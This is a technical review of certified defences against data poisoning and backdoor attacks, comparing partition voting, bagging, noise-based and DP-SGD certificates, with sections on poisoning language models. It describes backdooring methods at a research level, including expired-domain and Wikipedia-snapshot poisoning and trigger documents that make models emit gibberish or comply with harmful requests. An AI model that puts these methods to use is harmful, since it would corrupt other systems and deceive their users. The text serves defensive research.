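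All three triggers have the same length, so the certified figures hardly vary between them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, however, they range from 15.9 per cent for the one-pixel trigger to 9.2 per cent for the blended pattern. This gap doesn't show that the certificate is weaker against blended triggers, because each attack fools a different set of images and results in a different set of trained models.

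The other defences are empirical and try to find and remove poisoned training images. Activation clustering groups images by the network's internal responses, Spectral Signature looks for unusual directions in those responses, and the Sphere defence removes outliers after reducing the data to fewer dimensions. At least one of them had higher empirical accuracy than RAB for every trigger on MNIST and ImageNette, while RAB had the highest on CIFAR-10. These tests used fixed triggers that were not designed to evade the defences.

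RAB's own empirical accuracy is an upper limit on its certified accuracy. Weber and colleagues also describe the empirical accuracy of the other defences as an upper limit, but this is incorrect. On MNIST with the one-pixel trigger, Spectral Signature classified 3.4 per cent of the triggered images correctly, while RAB certified 23.5 per cent. In some other settings, RAB's certified accuracy is far below the accuracy of the best empirical defence. For the blended trigger on ImageNette, activation clustering reached 46.3 per cent, five times RAB's certified figure.

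RAB reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on MNIST, by 1.4 to 3.0 on ImageNette and by 2.6 to 3.7 on CIFAR-10. These losses are small, but accuracy was already low without the defence because fine-tuning used so few images. The undefended CIFAR-10 classifier got 60 per cent right, which is poor by current standards.

The nearest-neighbour version of RAB did best on Spambase, where it classified 50.0 to 58.3 per cent of the successful triggered emails correctly. No other defence got more than 9.6 per cent right. RAB's figures are close to 6/11, 1/2 and 7/12, so they may be based on only a few emails, as may its certified accuracy on this dataset.

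Weber and colleagues also tried differentially private networks as base models. They expected the votes to be more consistent if training responded less to individual examples, but certified accuracy didn't improve significantly. The privacy guarantee for a single training run can support a certificate directly, as in the methods based on DP-SGD, but RAB calculates its certificate from the votes and doesn't use that guarantee.

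### Certified rate in federated learning

In federated learning, the central server never sees the clients' training examples, so it can't add noise to them or divide them into parts. In Xie and colleagues' method, the server instead modifies the shared model after combining the clients' updates in each round. It clips the model's parameters, scaling them down if their overall norm exceeds a set limit, and then adds Gaussian noise to them.

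Clipping stops a malicious client from gaining influence by pushing the parameters to extreme values, and the noise hides small differences between a poisoned model and a clean one. To classify a test input, the server adds fresh noise to many copies of the finished model and takes a vote among them. The copies come from a single training run, so each extra vote takes much less computation than in RAB, which trains another network for every vote.

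The certificate depends on the size of the backdoor, the number of malicious clients, the share of their examples that they poison and the number of training rounds. A client with ten poisoned examples among 100 can therefore affect the certificate differently from a client with ten among 1,000. Converting a radius from this method to a share of all training data also requires knowing how the data are divided among clients.

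Xie and colleagues describe their experiments as the first benchmark for certified robustness against backdoors in federated learning. They plot certified rate beside certified accuracy, so readers can see how many of the certified predictions are wrong.

### Backdoors in a full training set

In their 2026 experiments, Rose and Oprea gave backdoor certificates a harder test than the RAB benchmark does. They trained every network from random starting values on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or a two-class version of either, and measured certified accuracy on the whole test set. The two-class version of CIFAR-10 contains only aeroplanes and birds.

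In the backdoor experiments, the attacker cannot change the labels but may change each poisoned training image and the test image by a length of up to 1 for digits, or 0.5 for photographs. On the ones and sevens, RAB certified nothing when more than 0.5 per cent of the training images were poisoned. Rose and Oprea's combination of bagging and Gaussian noise kept a certified accuracy of over 45 per cent with 2 per cent of the images (260) poisoned. In RAB's unit, the changes to those 260 images have a combined length of about 16, compared with about 0.25 in the original MNIST experiment.

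RAB's formula would have made it fail however well the networks learned. Rose and Oprea used 10,000 votes, noise of up to σ = 1 and a Bonferroni correction over the test images and classes. With these settings, even a unanimous vote supports a combined length of only 2.96, which allows seven poisoned training images (0.05 per cent of the training set) and the trigger on the test image.

Bagging helps because each network in this experiment is trained on only 100 of the 13,007 training images. At 2 per cent poisoning, an average bag contains two poisoned images, while the full training set contains 260. At σ = 1, certifying a digit requires about 95 per cent of the votes, compared with 84 per cent if the attacker changes only the test image. This threshold is high, but networks trained on ones and sevens can sometimes reach it.

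The comparison is fair in that both methods face the same attacker, test set and number of votes, but it tests RAB outside the fine-tuning setting that suits it best. The result therefore supports using bagging for large training sets. A defender can't use it to choose between the two methods for a small fine-tuning job.

A certified accuracy of 45 per cent is below the slightly more than 50 per cent that a classifier would reach on these test images by always answering 1. However, RAB gave no certificates at this level.

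Rose and Oprea ran separate experiments in which the attacker could change the labels and pixels of training images but not the test image. With strong noise added to both labels and pixels, some certificates held with up to 3.5 per cent of the training images of ones and sevens poisoned, or 455 images. Plain bagging, also with bags of 30 images, can't certify beyond 2.28 per cent, because at that point half of the bags contain a poisoned image.

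Smaller bags would also raise the limit for plain bagging, to 3.58 per cent with 19 images per bag, which is slightly more than Rose and Oprea achieved with noise. But each network would then learn from fewer digits, so its votes would probably be less consistent. A useful comparison would use the best bag size for each method instead of 30 for both.

Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. In tests against attacks that change only the pixels of training images, it was competitive only when the attacker had a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to an image. Even then, it beat Gaussian noise only slightly, at poisoning rates of 1.5 per cent or more. Changing the noise distribution therefore seems unlikely to produce large gains.

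### Partition voting and private training

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* compares partition voting with DP-SGD, the private training procedure that clips each example's gradient and adds noise. Both methods use the same network, pretrained on ImageNet, and the attacker may add or remove training examples. For CIFAR-10, partition voting uses 100 models, and DP-SGD makes eight passes over the training data in batches averaging 128 images.

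Saxena and colleagues note that, at these settings, DP-SGD behaves much like a single addition of Gaussian noise. This allows a rough calculation of what its votes can certify. Each altered example has a probability of 128/50,000 of entering a batch, where it can move the sum of the gradients by at most 1. The noise on that sum has a standard deviation of 3. Eight passes take 3,125 steps, and the attacker's effect grows with the square root of that number. In total, R additions or removals shift the result by

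R × √3,125 × (128/50,000) ÷ 3 = 0.048R

standard deviations. With two classes, the prediction is certified while this is less than Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the leading label's share of the votes. The table compares this with partition voting at the same vote share, ignoring sampling error and assuming that the leader wins ties.

| Leading label's share of the votes | Changes certified, partition voting | Changes certified, DP-SGD |
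|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 40 | 26 |
| 95% | 45 | 34 |
| 99% | 49 | 48 |
| 99.9% | Not possible with 100 models | 64 |

Partition voting with 100 models can certify at most 50 changes to the training set. If the defender trained 1,000 models with DP-SGD and they all agreed, sampling error would limit the radius to 51 changes, so DP-SGD needs a nearly unanimous vote to match partition voting's limit. Both limits are about 0.1 per cent of CIFAR-10.

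The vote shares may differ because each DP-SGD model learns from all 50,000 images but with noisy gradients, whereas each partition model learns from only about 500 images without that noise. More passes over the data could make the DP-SGD models more accurate, but would also give the attacker more influence. Doubling the number of passes would reduce the certified number by a factor of √2 if the votes stayed the same.

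Saxena and colleagues report higher certified accuracy for DP-SGD than an earlier analysis by Liu and colleagues (2023). They also argue that the earlier analysis fails to account for several altered examples landing in the same batch, where together they can move the sum of gradients by several times the limit for one example. They derived a corrected version for the comparison. If they are right, the earlier certified accuracies could be too high, and a table that copied them would favour the faulty calculation.

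The backdoor experiments added Gaussian noise to the test image and repeated the comparison. On CIFAR-10, they compared 100 partitions with ten passes of DP-SGD, and on MNIST, 100 or 130 partitions with eight passes. A further MNIST experiment limited the size of the changes to each training image and allowed a change of 0.2 to the test image, with noise of σ = 0.2. A prediction needs 84 per cent of the votes to withstand that change to the test image alone, so probably many predictions cannot be certified even if the attacker poisons no training data.

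### Pretrained models and the data behind them

Pretraining makes high certified accuracy easier to achieve. A CIFAR-10 partition of 500 photographs is very little data for training a network from scratch, but a network already trained on over a million ImageNet photographs needs far fewer examples. Levine and Feizi did not pretrain their partition models. If Saxena and colleagues certify more CIFAR-10 images with the same voting rule, the improvement may come from pretraining rather than from the certificate.

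The same caution applies to the results of Weber and colleagues. Their networks had been trained on other data before being trained on the 60 digits or 50 photographs. The certificate assumes that nobody tampered with that earlier training, so it does not cover an attacker who poisoned even a few of the pretraining images.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*, pass the noisy training images through an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, and then train the classifier on the cleaned-up images. The guarantee covers clean-label attacks whose perturbations have a limited ℓ2 norm. Denoising doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the proof treats every step after the noise is added as part of the base classifier.

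This is a promising way to keep the votes consistent under stronger noise, but it requires the defender to place some trust in the diffusion model. A benchmark comparing this method with a classifier trained from scratch would also need to report what data the diffusion model was trained on. If that data included clean images similar to the test set, the defender would have information that the attacker was assumed unable to alter. Whether a defender has such information in practice depends on where the pretrained model came from.

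## Attack experiments and checks of the certificates

Certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum. If a defender computes it on clean training data, no attack within the stated limits can push the classifier's accuracy below it. An attack experiment gives a maximum instead, because the worst possible attack must do at least as much damage as the one someone tried. For the same classifier, test inputs and threat model,

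certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack tried.

If certified accuracy is 40 per cent and the strongest known attack leaves 75 per cent of the answers right, worst-case accuracy is between 40 and 75 per cent. Researchers could narrow that range with a better proof, which would raise the lower figure, or a better attack, which would reduce the upper one.

Attacks can also test the proofs. If an attack within the certified radius changes the prediction, the certificate is false, which should almost never happen at 99.9 per cent confidence. Failed attacks are weaker evidence that a certificate is correct, because ordinary networks are usually less fragile than the worst case in the proof. A radius could therefore be slightly too large without any attack revealing the error.

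### Loose proofs and weak attacks

A loose proof can account for part of the gap. Lecuyer and colleagues' first guarantees for noisy votes were valid but smaller than necessary. Rose and Oprea recount how a second team improved them with Rényi divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are, before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the largest possible radius. Each improvement increased the radius that could be certified for a given vote, without any change to the classifier.

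Even a tight certificate can leave a gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, because it has to hold for the least robust base classifier consistent with the votes, and the defender's actual classifier may be much more robust.

Using upper bounds instead of exact divergences can also make the certificates from Rose and Oprea's framework somewhat looser, and when a defender combines pointwise certificates over a whole test set, the resulting guarantee is looser still.

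The gap may also be due to a weak attack. Rosenfeld and colleagues got close to their certified figures by choosing label flips to defeat their own defence. Random flips would probably have left a much larger gap, even with the same proof and classifier.

### A test against a malware backdoor

Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN, their combination of partition voting and evasion checks, against a known backdoor attack on malware detectors. Their dataset, EMBER, has 600,000 programs for training and 200,000 for testing, each described by 2,351 features. The attack changed up to three features that strongly influence a detector's decision. It did this in 0.1 per cent of the training programs, all of them harmless, without changing their labels. The detector learns to associate the changed values with harmless software, and the attacker then gives malware the same values.

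The table shows the results for malware carrying the trigger. For the last three defences, "wrong" counts only certified wrong answers, and the detector abstains if it has no certificate.

| Defence | Wrong | Right | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 33.6% | Never |
| Spectral Signature, a filter for poisoned examples | 65.5% | 34.5% | Never |
| Isolation Forest, an outlier detector | 36.3% | 63.7% | Never |
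| PECAN without its evasion check | 25.5% | 74.5% | Never |
| Partition voting, certified against poisoning only | 24.9% | 19.6% | 55.5% |
| CROWN-IBP, certified against altered test inputs only | 6.6% | 29.1% | 64.4% |
| PECAN | 1.2% | 21.4% | 77.4% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the result as a fall in attack success from 66.37 to 1.18 per cent. Without the evasion check, the networks voted on every sample and were wrong on 25.47 per cent of the malware. That is the fairer figure to compare with 66.37 per cent, because both detectors always answer. Most of the further fall to 1.18 per cent comes from abstentions. Adding the certificates withheld wrong answers on 24 per cent of the malware, but also right answers on 53 per cent.

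The high abstention rate follows from the size of the attack. The 600 altered programs count as 1,200 insertions and deletions, and PECAN used 3,000 networks. A certificate therefore requires about 2,700 networks, or 90 per cent, to predict the same label, with a proof for each that the trigger cannot change its prediction. This requirement is hard to meet because each network was trained on only about 200 programs.

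Whether 1.18 per cent is a good result depends on what the user does with the files on which PECAN abstains. If the user blocks them all, hardly any malware gets through, but some harmless programs may be blocked too. If the user lets them run, 78.6 per cent of the malware gets through, which is worse than having no defence.

The remaining 1.18 per cent are not really successes for the attacker, because PECAN would have missed these files anyway. Its certificate guarantees that PECAN would have classified the original malware the same way after training on clean data.

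Zhang and colleagues computed the certificates from the poisoned training set, so the 21.39 per cent proves that this attack left those correct answers unchanged. The figure is not a minimum for every attack of this size, because two attacks that each alter 600 programs can produce training sets that differ in 1,200 programs, which is more than the certified limit.

The comparison with the empirical defences is less precise than the table suggests. Their figures are averages over five runs, with a standard error of 8 percentage points for Isolation Forest and 11 for the undefended network, so the plain vote's 11-point advantage over Isolation Forest could be partly due to chance. The attack also targets an ordinary detector, not a vote. An attacker who knew how PECAN assigns programs to networks could try to poison as many networks as possible, so 25.47 per cent is probably not the plain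 vote's worst possible result.

### Changes that a certificate does not cover

The row for partition voting shows how a valid certificate can fail to protect its user. The detector gave certified wrong answers on 24.87 per cent of the malware with triggers, but on only 1.97 per cent of the same malware without them. The certificate covers the poisoning and holds the test file fixed, so it proves that partition voting would have called those triggered files harmless even after training on clean data. The trigger alone was enough to fool the detector on these files, which makes sense because the attack chooses features that detectors rely on.

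CROWN-IBP has the opposite limitation, because its certificate covers changes to the test file but not to the training data. It was certifiably wrong on 6.58 per cent of the malware with triggers and 5.76 per cent of the malware without them.

Even a certificate against backdoors has to suit the kind of trigger. Feature Partition Aggregation, a defence by Hammoudeh and Lowd, trains each model on all the examples but gives it a separate subset of the features. A trigger that always uses the same three features can therefore affect at most three models. Under the original attack, this defence classified 34.3 per cent of the malware correctly, compared with 21.4 per cent for PECAN.

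Zhang and colleagues then used three different triggers of three features each, so Feature Partition Aggregation had to guard against nine altered features. Its share of correct answers fell to 13.1 per cent, while PECAN's was 27.0 per cent. Feature Partition Aggregation also gives no protection if the attacker changes labels or adds or removes examples. PECAN's certificate covers all these changes, which helps to explain why PECAN did worse on the attack that suits Feature Partition Aggregation.

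Poisoning can also weaken certificates against altered test inputs (evasion certificates). Mehra and colleagues (2021) lowered the certified accuracy of models with such certificates by poisoning their training data. Each certificate still correctly describes the poisoned model. But a defender who trains for robustness on untrusted data may get fewer certificates than clean data would have given, or certificates that cover smaller alterations, and evasion certificates offer no guarantee against that.

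### A disputed proof

A certificate can also fail because of a mistake in its proof. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, used DP-SGD to derive certificates against poisoning. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* claims that their proof underestimates the combined effect of several poisoned examples.

The disagreement is about sensitivity, the most that altered data can change the sum of gradients before the noise is added. Clipping limits one example's contribution to 1, so r examples in the same batch can change the sum by up to r. According to Saxena and colleagues, Liu and colleagues apply a theorem that assumes a sensitivity of 1 for datasets that differ in up to r examples, but they establish that limit only for datasets that differ in one example.

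The resulting formula does allow for the greater chance that a batch contains poison. If each example enters a batch with probability q, the chance of at least one altered example is

p = 1 − (1 − q)ʳ.

The formula treats every affected batch as if the sum of clipped gradients could move by only 1. For example, if every batch contains the whole training set, then q = 1 and p = 1 for any r. The formula would then give the same guarantee against 100 altered examples as against one, although 100 clipped gradients can move the sum 100 times as far.

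Saxena and colleagues correct the formula by dividing the noise level σ by r, which has the same effect as letting the sum move by r. The correction is safe, but it treats every affected batch as if it contained all r altered examples. In their CIFAR-10 setting, q is 128/50,000. With ten altered examples, about 2.5 per cent of batches contain any of them, and 98.9 per cent of those batches contain exactly one.

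The size of the error can be estimated for that setting, with σ = 3 and 3,125 training steps. For the Rényi divergence of order 2, the formula gives each step a divergence of

ln(1 + p² × (e^(s²/σ²) − 1)),

where s is the assumed movement of the sum, and the total D is the sum over all steps. If the losing labels have a share b of the votes before the attack, their share afterwards is at most √(b × e^D). A unanimous vote by 1,000 models, at 99.9 per cent confidence, gives a b of at most 0.69 per cent. With two classes, a certificate then requires D to be below 3.59.

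| How the calculation treats an affected batch | Added examples certified |
|---|---|
| The sum moves by 1, as in the disputed formula | 40 |
| The sum moves by the actual number of altered examples in the batch | 38 |
| The sum moves by r, as in the corrected formula | 4 |

The mistake thus adds only two examples to the radius here, whereas the correction removes 36. Saxena and colleagues' privacy-profile method tracks how many altered examples enter each batch and makes better use of the votes. The rough calculation for DP-SGD in the previous section gave this method a radius of 51 for the same unanimous vote. The radius from the disputed formula would therefore be correct in this setting, although its derivation is invalid, and no attack could expose the mistake.

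The error would matter much more if each batch were a larger share of the training set. If each batch held a tenth of the data and the attacker had altered 40 examples, an average batch would contain four of them, but the formula would account for only one. The effect on the accuracies that Liu and colleagues published therefore depends on their batch sizes and noise levels, and the calculation for CIFAR-10 doesn't show how large it is. The calculation does suggest that some of the new method's advantage over the corrected formula comes from the correction being conservative.

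Liu and colleagues revised their paper in March 2024, about two years before the criticism appeared, and do not seem to have replied to it publicly. Rose and Oprea cited both papers in October 2026. In their review of earlier work, they credit Liu and colleagues with improving the group privacy analysis, the part of the proof that covers several altered examples, and don't mention the dispute.

### Checking a certificate by deriving it again

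Attack experiments often miss small mistakes of this kind, so deriving a certificate a second way is often a better check. Rose and Oprea used f-divergences to rederive the certificates for BagFlip and for bagging when the attacker replaces training examples, and got identical results. The original derivations, in the BagFlip paper and by Jia and colleagues for bagging, used a different argument, so the old and new derivations are less likely to share a mathematical mistake.

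They also rederived Saxena and colleagues' formula for partition voting with noise on the test image. Their version counts altered parts of the training set instead of altered examples, and a defender who overlooked this could claim twice the true radius for replacements.

Another useful test would use a small, deliberately fragile classifier, such as one whose answer depends on a single training label or on whether a batch contains any altered example. The defender could calculate the effect of an attack exactly and compare it with the radius the software reports. An ordinary neural network is a less sensitive test because its robustness can hide an error in the proof or the code.

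### Does certified robustness amount to security?

Recent position papers argue that a certificate does not make a system secure. A certificate is a mathematical result about changes within a stated limit, whereas a secure system has to withstand whatever an attacker does, including changes beyond that limit. The malware test supports this argument, since a trigger defeated partition voting without contradicting any of its certificates. PECAN covered both parts of the attack, but it abstained on more than three-quarters of the malware, so someone still has to decide what to do with those files.

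Users may also take "certified" to mean safe. A user who sees only the certificate may trust a certified wrong answer more than an ordinary prediction. The time certification takes also matters for practical security. Zhang and colleagues report that a more precise evasion check would take 42 minutes to certify one small photograph with 100 networks of a standard design, which they consider infeasible at present.

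Defenders of certification reply that a certificate, though limited, is the only kind of guarantee that no new attack can overturn. *Enhancing the Antidote* points out that defences against specific attacks generally offer no guarantee, so a novel attack may defeat them. A valid certificate holds against every attack within its limits, including methods no one has seen before. This depends on the certificate being valid, and that paper's own proof is disputed. But others can find a mistake in a proof, state it exactly and correct it, whereas an empirical defence offers no proof to check.

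Both sides can be right because they make different claims. A certificate rules out a defined set of attacks, but the system's security also depends on what the attacker can do outside that set.

Zhang and colleagues argue for using certified and empirical defences together. Certificates rule out attacks that use very little poison, so an attacker has to use more, which should make the poison easier for filters to find. In their experiment, several filters struggled to find the poison when it made up only 0.1 per cent of the training set, which supports using certificates against such small attacks. Supporting the rest of the argument would require showing that filters catch attacks just beyond the certified radius, including attacks designed to evade them.

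## Evidence from real training pipelines

Whether a certified radius is large enough depends on how much of a real training set an attacker can tamper with. Benchmark experiments can't measure this, because the researchers choose the amount of poison themselves. Studies of web data estimate how much data an attacker can control and the minimum needed for an attack to work.

### How much data an attacker can control

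Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain name expires, whoever buys it can serve new images at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent of the image dataset LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05 per cent of LAION-400M or 0.10 per cent of COYO-700M.

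An attack can succeed even though the attacker can't change the captions. Carlini and colleagues simulated one by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and training a model on it. The model gave a chosen image the wrong label in 60 per cent of attempts.

Text is vulnerable in a similar way. Developers often train language models on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and an attacker who knows when the next snapshot is due can edit a page just before it. Moderators may remove the edit within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot. By one estimate from the same research, an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text this way, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a dataset for training language models.

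Carlini and colleagues searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison them, and found none. They also recommended that dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each image, so that users can detect replacements. Such checks reduce the amount of data an attacker can control, which makes a given certified radius more useful, but they can't detect images that were already malicious when the maintainers first listed them.

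### How little an attacker needs

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch to measure how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and their training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it.

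With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed, but 250 were enough at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but this did not weaken the attack.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the training data included 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples.

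Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex backdoors may need more poisoned documents. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the fine-tuning that a commercial model would receive.

### Counts and shares

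The 250 documents that were enough to poison the largest language model tested far outnumber the changes that some certificates cover. Levine and Feizi certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against only nine insertions or deletions. But nine changes are a larger share of the training data. They make up 0.018 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set, over 100 times the share of the language model's training tokens that the 250 documents made up.

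Partition voting shows why the two comparisons differ. To withstand 250 insertions, a defence must split the training set into at least 500 parts, even if all the models agree. With 500 parts, each model trains on N/500 of the N documents, and that number grows with the dataset.

If the attacker instead controls a fixed share s of the data, the number of insertions also grows with N, so the defender needs more parts. Each part can hold at most 1/(2s) examples, however large the dataset is. For a share of 0.01 per cent, the limit is 5,000 examples.

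| Training examples | Largest part that withstands 250 insertions | Largest part that withstands 0.01% insertions |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 million | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 billion | 2 million | 5,000 |

A larger dataset makes it easier to certify against a fixed number of poisoned documents, but no easier to certify against poisoning of a fixed share of the dataset.

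Replaced images are even harder to defend against, because each counts as two changes. To withstand the $60 attack on LAION-400M, a defender would need about 163,000 models, each trained on at most 2,500 images. For the $1,000 attack on COYO-700M, the limit would be 250 images per model.

The larger budget is safer for a defender to plan around, because the figure of 250 documents comes from attacks on undefended models, and an attacker who knows about the defence can use everything he controls. A radius of 250 would still rule out the smallest attack that Souly and colleagues found to work.

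The proof is probably very pessimistic, because it assumes that a single poisoned document gives the attacker full control of a model's vote. Souly and colleagues found that even 100 documents were too few. If each of 500 models needed about 250 documents, an attacker would need roughly 62,500 to control half of the votes. Nobody has shown that the same number applies to models trained on such small parts of the data, so this only roughly indicates the gap between the certificate and a realistic attack.

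### The cost of certifying a pretraining run

Certificates based on adding noise to the training data have typically needed 1,000 to 10,000 training runs, even for small images. Most developers could not repeat a pretraining run that many times. For the 13-billion-parameter model, training on 1,000 noisy copies of the dataset would mean processing 260 trillion tokens. Souly and colleagues trained only nine models of that size in what they describe as the largest experiments of their kind.

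The number of runs can be misleading, though, because some methods train each model on only a small part of the data. The table compares each method's total training with that of one ordinary run, assuming the same model size and number of passes over the data.

| Method | Models | Data per model | Total training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the whole training set | 1,000 to 10,000 | All of it | 1,000 to 10,000 runs |
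| Partition voting, 500 parts | 500 | 1/500 | 1 run |
| Bagging, with bags of the same size | 1,000 | 1/500 | 2 runs |
| Finite Aggregation, each example used 32 times | 16,000 | 1/500 | 32 runs |

Partition voting is feasible by this measure, but the models would be poor. Dividing 260 billion tokens into 500 parts leaves 520 million for each model. Under the common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which Souly and colleagues followed, that is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters, a twenty-third the size of their smallest. A vote among 500 such models would almost certainly be much less capable than a single model trained on all the data. The defender would also have to run all 500 models for every answer.

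### Text classifiers and trigger words

A certificate for text classification can use the fact that triggers often consist of a few words. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides the vocabulary instead of the training examples. A hash function assigns every word to one of m groups, and each of m classifiers sees only the words in its own group, in both the training texts and the test text. The classifiers then vote on the label.

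A trigger word can affect only one classifier, however many training texts contain it. If eight of nine classifiers label a film review positive and one labels it negative, no trigger of up to three words can change the majority label. The certificate covers trigger words in both the training texts and the test text. It also covers triggers that rearrange a sentence, because the method sorts the words each classifier receives into a fixed order.

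Dividing a text's words into groups loses some of its meaning. One classifier may receive "good" while another receives the "not" that preceded it, and using more groups leaves each classifier with fewer words. A trigger that rewrites a whole text in a distinctive style could also change far more words than the radius allows. If the attacker also changes labels, the certificate compares two models trained with the same false labels, as RAB's does.

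Pei and colleagues adapted partition voting and bagging to text and found that they gave useful guarantees only when the attacker poisoned a very small share of the training texts, such as less than 1 per cent. *TextGuard* had higher certified accuracy than both on three datasets. However, the comparison depends on the attacker, because a radius measured in words is more useful against someone who puts a short trigger in thousands of texts, while a radius measured in examples is more useful against someone who completely rewrites a few.

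A clean-label attack on film reviews succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time against *TextGuard* and over 90 per cent of the time against the empirical defences tested. Some of *TextGuard*'s protection may come from optional techniques that preserve word order but remove the guarantee.

Partition voting can still work well in practice on text. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) presents an attack that needs a fifth as much poisoned data as a standard one, and a variant of partition voting was the best defence against it. The paper lists the resources needed to train so many classifiers as a limitation.

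Researchers have also applied randomised smoothing to language models. Sun, Sen and Ruan (2024), in *CROWD*, study certificates against backdoors for smoothed text classifiers. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, describe another method from 2025 that randomises the text and uses a tree search. They argue that none of this earlier work directly certifies generated text against poisoned training data.

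### When the output is free text

For a chatbot, the equivalent of an unchanged label would be an answer with every word unchanged. This is usually stricter than the user needs. An answer that begins "To clean the surface" is no worse than one that begins "You should clean the surface", but advice to mix bleach with ammonia is dangerous with either opening.

Ghitu and Wicker define two kinds of guarantee. An answer is stable if an attack within the radius cannot change any of its tokens, and valid if such an attack cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output. Both guarantees use partition voting, with the models voting on each token in turn.

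Suppose 50 models vote on the first word of an answer. Twenty choose "You", 18 choose "To", and the other 12 choose various harmless words. Changing two votes could make "To" win, so the stability radius is 1. To make a harmful word win, the attacker has to overtake both leading words, which requires changing 14 votes. The validity radius is therefore 13, assuming the harmful word loses ties.

Longer answers are harder to certify because each token depends on those before it. If an attacker changes the third token, the certificate for the fourth no longer applies, because it holds only for the original first three. Ghitu and Wicker calculate a radius for each position and take the smallest. This is necessary to certify that the whole answer stays the same, since one changed token breaks that guarantee. It is stricter than necessary for ruling out a specific harmful phrase, because the attacker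 would have to produce every token in the phrase.

The models can also vote on whole phrases, which is faster because they don't have to wait for each other after every token. But their votes may then be split among many slightly different wordings.

### Certificates for tool calls and chatbot answers

In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model to choose among software tools, such as one for making a payment. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and treated all the other valid tool calls as harmful outputs. The median validity radius was 249 out of a maximum of 250, which they describe as resistance to an attacker who modifies 0.5 per cent of the training data.

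That description overstates the guarantee. Their radius is the smallest number of changes with which an attack might succeed, so the certificate covers 248 changes. Their formal threat model also counts a modified example as two changes, so the guarantee covers 124 modified examples, or about 0.25 per cent.

The vote chose the correct tool in 67 per cent of test cases, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker report this accuracy separately from the radii, so their median radius is closer to a certified rate than to a certified accuracy. At least half of the answers had a radius of 249 or more, but some of those may have been wrong. The share of answers that were both correct and certified at that radius could be anywhere from 17 to 67 per cent.

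They also certified chatbots trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. With 20 parts, the radius can't exceed about ten. The table shows the results for one of the three models, which has about one billion parameters. The last column gives the average length of a harmful answer that the certificate rules out.

| Changes to the training data | First token cannot change | Average length that cannot change | First token cannot become harmful | Average harmful length ruled out |
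|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 6.1 tokens | 100% | 20.8 tokens |
| 5 | 70.2% | 1.4 tokens | 99.1% | 19.3 tokens |
| 9 | 45.5% | 0.5 tokens | 54.8% | 9.2 tokens |

Only about six tokens of a typical answer are certified as stable against even one change to the training data. Validity certificates last much longer, but each rules out only one particular harmful answer, so an attacker could aim for a different wording with the same meaning.

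A collective certificate for batches of 100 prompts raised the 54.8 per cent to 99 per cent.

The vote also helped against attacks far beyond the certified radius. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 per cent of the preference data to insert a chosen subject, such as Tesla, into the model's answers. Their most successful attack worked 48.9 per cent of the time against a single model and 5.7 per cent of the time against the vote. This result doesn't follow from the certificates, because an attack that large would normally put poison in every part.

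Speed is a practical obstacle. The untuned model took 0.3 seconds to choose a tool, but running all 500 fine-tuned models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds. Running them in parallel could restore the original speed but would need much more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent and the median radius to 163.

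These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor introduced by 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data could be present in all of them. If the backdoor survived fine-tuning, the models might vote unanimously for the attacker's answer, which would then receive the largest possible certified radius.
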